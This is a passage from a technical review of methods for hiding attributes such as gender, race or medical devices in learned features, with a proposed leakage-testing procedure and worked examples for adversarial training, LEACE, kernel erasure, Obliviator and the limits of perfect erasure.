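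He and colleagues found this pattern in real X-ray features after removing the overall linear trace of the tube. An attack on all patients together did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, yet tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They recommend scoring the attacker separately for each value of the task label and checking each score as well as the average, because the average can hide a group where the attack works well.

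### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure for developers who want to claim that features hide an attribute.

1. Freeze the exact encoder that will go into use, and attack every output or layer that an outsider could obtain.

2. Collect data that took no part in training the encoder, and divide it by person, so that nobody appears in more than one of the attacker's training, validation and test sets. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of networks pretrained on brain recordings, a measure of leakage was 0.860 for people the attacker had already seen and 0.477 for new people. These encoders had no adversarial training. If real attackers will hold labelled records of the same people, test that case as well, and report the two results separately.

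3. Balance the attribute within each task label, or score each label separately. Liu and colleagues, for example, balanced five recorded race categories so that chance was 20%.

4. Train fresh attackers of rising capacity, starting with a logistic regression, then the discriminator's own design, then wider and deeper networks and other kinds of classifier. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, warn that protection from adversarial training is tied to the adversary used and may fail against a stronger one. In *FairNVT* (2026), which hides attributes partly by adding noise, attackers with extra hidden layers recovered more than the standard one. If accuracy is still rising at the largest attacker, the test has not found the limit. Where outsiders can run the encoder, add the mapping step as well.

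5. Run the same attackers on features from a network trained without any hiding. An attacker that fails there as well is too weak to prove anything. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) treats a chance-level score as interpretable only after this check. There, an attacker that recovered words from undefended features at more than six times its baseline recovered nothing from the defended ones. On a different set of undefended features, however, the same attacker scored close to chance, so the comparison has to use the same kind of features. Training on shuffled labels gives a further check, since any apparent success there is a flaw in the test.

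6. Repeat the whole test with several random seeds, for the encoder as well as the attackers, and report the worst result along with the average. Someone who obtains the features gets them from one particular encoder, which may be one of the leaky ones.

7. Choose the best attacker on the validation set and report its score on the test set. If 20 useless attackers each made independent guesses on 10,000 examples, the best would score about 50.9%, so picking the winner on the test set would create a small leak out of noise. To estimate the uncertainty, resample people and not records, because records from one person are not independent.

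8. Count scores below chance as leakage if they are further from it than sampling error allows. The attacker that got gender right 42.8% of the time is an example. With 200 labelled and independent examples from the new data, an outsider would discover about 98% of the time that reversing its answers works better.

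## Experiments with stronger adversaries and other removal methods

Wider discriminators, larger weights on the adversarial loss, and ensembles of adversaries reduced leakage in Elazar and Goldberg's tests but did not eliminate it. Other researchers trained the encoder toward a different target, dropped the adversary, or edited the features after training. Some of these methods prevent a stated class of attackers from recovering the attribute. How much task accuracy they lose depends mostly on how closely the attribute is related to the task.

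### Training the encoder towards chance

Gradient reversal can push the discriminator below chance, where its errors still reveal the attribute. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, instead train the encoder to maximize the entropy of the discriminator's predictions, while the discriminator minimizes its usual loss. Entropy is highest when the discriminator gives every value of the attribute the same probability, so this objective doesn't reward pushing the discriminator below chance. The encoder's adversarial update needs no attribute labels, because the entropy depends only on the predictions.

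In the one-number example with w = 1, this rule pushes a source feature towards zero with strength z σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The push is 0 at z = 0, so the features stop where the domains coincide. It is 0.197 at z = 1 but only 0.033 at z = 5, so a very confident discriminator still gives the encoder little to learn from under this rule. The confusion loss pushes with strength 0.493 at z = 5.

Roy and Boddeti reported less leakage at high task accuracy on census and credit records, face photographs, and two collections of small photographs. But their change does not make the discriminator more capable, so a logistic discriminator would still miss an attribute stored as the product of two signs.

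Friedrich and colleagues also trained the encoder to bring the adversary's accuracy towards chance, and gave the adversary more time to train. They want hospitals to pool training data for software that finds names, dates and other identifying words in patients' notes. Each hospital would share features of its notes, with random noise added by the encoder. The adversary tries to tell whether two items, such as a set of features and a sequence of word vectors, come from the same sentence. In the false pairs, one identifying word is replaced by one of the N words whose vectors are closest to its own. With a larger N, the replacement can differ more from the original word, so the features must hide larger changes.

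Training has three phases:

1. The encoder and the task network train together.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the adversary trains.
3. The two sides alternate for one epoch each. First the task network and the adversary train on fixed features, then the encoder trains alone. The encoder's loss is the task loss plus the absolute difference between the adversary's loss and log 2, the loss of a blind guess.

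For comparison, they trained with ordinary gradient reversal. When the adversary then trained on the frozen features for 20 more epochs, it distinguished true pairs from false ones with more than 80% accuracy. With the three-phase method and N up to 500, the adversary was still at chance after another 50 epochs, even on its own training pairs. With N = 1,000, it always broke the protection. The method reduced task performance only slightly. At N = 100, the F1 score, which combines the share of identifying words the software finds with the share of its finds that are correct, fell from 97.67% to 97.40%.

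The attackers in this test had the same design and tasks as the adversary, so the result does not cover a network that tries to name the hidden word directly. The requirement was also weaker than it looks for the word vectors that gave the best score. On average, 7.4 of the 100 nearest neighbours of an identifying word contained the word itself, and hiding the difference between "Florida" and "Miami-Florida", for example, does little to hide the place.

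### Penalizing information without an adversary

A discriminator's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the features. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, minimize an upper bound instead. Because the encoder computes the features z from the input x alone, their information about the attribute a is

I(z; a) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | a)

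The first term on the right is the total information the features carry about the input. The second is the information they carry about the input when the attribute is already known. If these are 3 bits and 2.4 bits, the features carry 0.6 bits about the attribute.

The encoder adds noise, which keeps the first term finite, and the loss penalizes an upper bound on that term. A second network reconstructs the input from the features and the attribute. Because this network receives the attribute directly, the features don't need to contain it. In practice, the network recovers at most the second term. If it recovers 2.1 of that term's 2.4 bits, the bound on the leak is 0.9 bits, which overestimates the leak but is still a valid bound.

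A small upper bound on the information that features carry about the attribute would protect against every attacker. But the bound includes the entropy of the inputs given the attribute, which is constant during training but unknown for data such as photographs. Developers can therefore lower the bound without learning how many bits about the attribute remain, so they still have to test the features by attacking them. Moyer and colleagues reported results that matched or beat those of adversarial methods on fairness benchmarks. Song and Shmatikov attacked features trained with a similar information penalty and found that it protected better than adversarial training on some datasets but not on others.

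### Equal averages and linear attackers

Developers can also edit the encoder's output without changing the encoder, which can give an exact guarantee against linear attackers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute.

A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average feature vector. For any convex loss, such as the log loss, the predictor's average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. So if all groups share the same average feature vector, a constant predictor that always gives the output at that average does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant predictor lowers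 the log loss.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. For a yes/no attribute its formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4, and δ = (1, 1). An input at (1, 0), measured from the overall average, moves to (0.2, −0.8). The mean squared change over all inputs is 1.6. Removing each input's component along δ by orthogonal projection would also make the group averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 2.5.

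Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using features from the language model BERT to predict a person's profession while hiding their gender. Afterwards, a logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited features, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. This may be because removing gender from the overall averages does not remove it from the averages within each profession.

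LEACE also removes little, deleting 17 dimensions to hide 18 parts of speech in BERT's features. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the attribute and deletes the directions it uses. It deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and the parts of speech could still be predicted better than by guessing.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors because it constrains only averages. Suppose a feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one group, and 3 or −3 with equal probability in the other. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but a network that computes the feature's absolute value can tell which group every example belongs to.

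The leak is just as clear in real features. He et al. applied LEACE to features that four image models extracted from celebrity photographs, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On faces of new people, linear attackers reached an average AUC of 0.538 to 0.554, slightly above chance because LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit it. Attackers that were small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

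### Erasure when the attribute is related to the task

LEACE can hurt task performance when the attribute and the task label are correlated. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs averages 1 in patients with the condition and 0 in those without it, whether or not they have a tube. The score averages 0.88 across all patients with a tube and 0.11 across the rest. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so erasure must distort the score, for example by lowering it by 0.77 for every patient with a tube. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube then average 0.23, close to the 0 of healthy patients without a tube, so their condition is harder to detect. Among patients with the same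 diagnosis, a lower score now reveals who has a tube.

He and colleagues prove that, whenever the task and the attribute are associated, features that keep any linear signal about the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task label. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis and leaves the difference between diagnoses unchanged. The table gives AUCs for features from a model pretrained on chest X-rays.

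| | Original features | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, within a diagnosis, better of two attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUC by 0.176, and the conditional version recovered three quarters of that loss with almost the same leakage. Neither prevented leakage to nonlinear attackers. The evidence is weaker for patients without a collapsed lung, because only 170 of the X-rays show a tube but no collapsed lung. On the celebrity photographs, the conditional version helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

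A third method, which predicts the features from the attribute and subtracts the prediction, increased the leakage. The subtraction also removes the part of the difference between cases with and without tubes that comes from the diagnosis. A neural network's AUC for predicting tubes among cases with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original features.

### A classifier that starts using the attribute

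Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that adversarial removal can make a classifier use an attribute it had ignored. Their explanation depends on the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. When the classes can be separated, long training with the log loss tends toward the boundary with the largest margin.

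Suppose the features are two numbers, m and g. The sign of m gives a person's profession, and g is 1 for women and −1 for men. The people with m closest to zero follow the association between profession and gender, and the others go against it. The encoder outputs one number, and both the task classifier and the discriminator split it at zero, as in the paper's proof. A clean encoder outputs m, while a slanted one also uses gender and outputs (2m + g)/√5.

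| m | g | Clean encoder | Slanted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.24 |

With either encoder, the task classifier is right about all four people and the discriminator is right about two. But the slanted encoder has a larger margin, 1.34 against 1, so its task loss is lower. It also does better on the adversarial term, because even the best discriminator has a higher log loss on its output, 0.66 nats against 0.59. The slanted encoder does harm when it is used on new people. For a man with m = 0.3, the clean encoder outputs 0.3 and the classifier predicts the right profession, but the slanted encoder outputs −0.18 and the classifier predicts the wrong one.

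To measure this in real networks, Kumar and colleagues compared a classifier with one that ignores the attribute, using examples that go against the association. Their spuriousness score is the difference between the two accuracies, divided by the accuracy of the classifier that ignores the attribute. If the first classifier is right 60% of the time and the one that ignores the attribute is right 80% of the time, the score is 0.25.

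One task was to predict whether one sentence contradicts another while ignoring words such as "nobody" and "never". Adversarial training lowered the score for reliance on these words compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, it made no significant difference. Adding the adversary to a classifier that initially ignored the negation words raised its score at every strength of association tested.

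Iterative nullspace projection also failed their test. In a synthetic task, they gave it a classifier that ignored the attribute, so the method should have changed nothing, but task accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping early did not avoid the problem. In the setting where task label and attribute agreed in 80% of examples, changing the attribute in the text already moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% at a point when accuracy had only begun to drop.

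A developer whose goal is fairness should therefore check accuracy on the examples that go against the association, as well as attacking the features.

### Protection that lasts for one kernel

A natural way to resist nonlinear attackers is to apply linear erasure in the larger space that a kernel provides. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, training an eraser against a linear attacker in that space. Their method stopped particular nonlinear attackers from predicting the attribute, but the protection did not transfer to different ones.

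The reason is similar to the one for LEACE. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that kernel erasure guards only against attackers that are linear in the chosen kernel's space. For example, a kernel's space might contain a feature x and its square. In one group, x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other, x is 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. In both groups, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so no weighted sum of them beats a constant guess in log loss. But the groups share no values of x, so a small network can tell them apart every time.

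Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the features, unless developers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the features could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and a method that couldn't decrypt it couldn't selectively remove it.

### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

Recent methods aim to make the whole distribution of the features the same for every value of the attribute. *LEOPARD*, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), does this with a linear projection of limited rank, trained to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. A lower rank removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information in the features. The training does not force the group averages to be exactly equal, so a two-stage version applies a linear eraser first to keep the guarantee against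 linear attackers.

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, replaces the adversary with a formula, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*. The criterion adds up the squared covariances between functions of the features and functions of the attribute, over all the functions a kernel provides. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent. For a yes/no attribute, it is proportional to the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups.

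Each round has two steps. First, a small network learns to lower this measure between its output and the attribute, while keeping it high between its output and the earlier features (and the task labels, if available). Then an eigenvalue calculation finds functions of that output that carry the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Rounds continue until attackers score close to what they would get by always guessing the most common attribute value.

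Akbari and colleagues always report the best of ten attackers, which were three neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different random starts, and seven support vector machines with different settings. Their method reduced the best attacker to about the level of a blind guess when predicting gender from biographies and race from two sets of tweets. On BERT features fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left attackers 12 to 14 points above that level. Neither a network with five hidden layers nor several random forests did better than the original ten.

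An earlier version of the method shows why more than one kind of attacker was needed. It used a single eraser network with four hidden layers, without the repeated rounds. The neural attackers scored at chance, but a support vector machine identified gender with about 80% accuracy. After the eigenvalue step had reduced the number of features, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that they had missed information the features already contained.

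With fine-tuned biography features and no task labels, Obliviator lowered the attackers' accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 63% in about two minutes. Reducing it to chance took another 70 minutes on the same graphics processor.

The loss in task accuracy depended on the makeup of the sample. In one test, the task was to predict mood from the features of DeepMoji, a network pretrained on tweets with emojis, and the attribute to be erased was race. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of each mood's examples that came from one racial group, and did not let the eraser use the mood labels.

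| Best attacker's accuracy on race | Mood accuracy, 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

With no association between race and mood, almost completely hiding race lowered accuracy on mood by less than one point. In the 80% split it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and most of that loss came after the attackers' accuracy had fallen below 75%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. The loss also depends on the features. On biography features from the newer language model DeepSeek, with profession labels available to the eraser, completely removing gender caused only a mild loss of accuracy on profession.

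Obliviator could still leave a leak that none of these attackers found. Its kernel favours smooth functions, so with a finite sample it could miss an attribute stored in a very irregular pattern.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Perfect erasure is possible in principle, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much of the original information it can preserve. The analysis assumes a finite set of possible inputs, each of which belongs to only one group, as when a word's vector determines its gender category. If the erased features Z reveal nothing about the attribute A, then

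I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, two in each of two groups. Identifying the input takes 2 bits, one of which encodes the group. An eraser that maps the first input of each group to one output and the second to another hides the group perfectly and keeps the other bit.

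This works because the two groups have the same probabilities, up to reordering. The paper treats the limit as out of reach when the probabilities differ by more than their order, but an eraser that randomizes its output can reach it in at least some cases. Suppose one group splits 50/50 between its two inputs and the other splits 90/10, and the eraser uses three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both groups. In the first group, the first input always gives output 1, and the second gives output 2 or 3. In the second group, the first input gives output 1 or 2, and the second always gives output 3. The output is independent of the group, yet anyone who knows the group can work out the input from the output. If the groups are equally common, the features keep 0.735 bits, which is the limit.

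The bound covers all information about the input, so it does not determine how much task accuracy must fall. An eraser could keep most of that information but remove what the task needs, or remove a lot that the task doesn't use.

The paper's own eraser also maps every group onto a common distribution. On synthetic data with known probabilities, it hid the attribute perfectly, and when the groups had equal distributions it kept as much other information as perfect erasure allows. LEACE kept much of the information in the synthetic data but leaked the attribute, while two nonlinear methods hid the attribute but lost most of the other information. On real features, such as GPT-4 text embeddings with 3,072 numbers each, the eraser must first estimate each group's distribution from a sample. It leaked less than the other methods and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones, but perfect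 erasure is guaranteed only if the estimates are exact.
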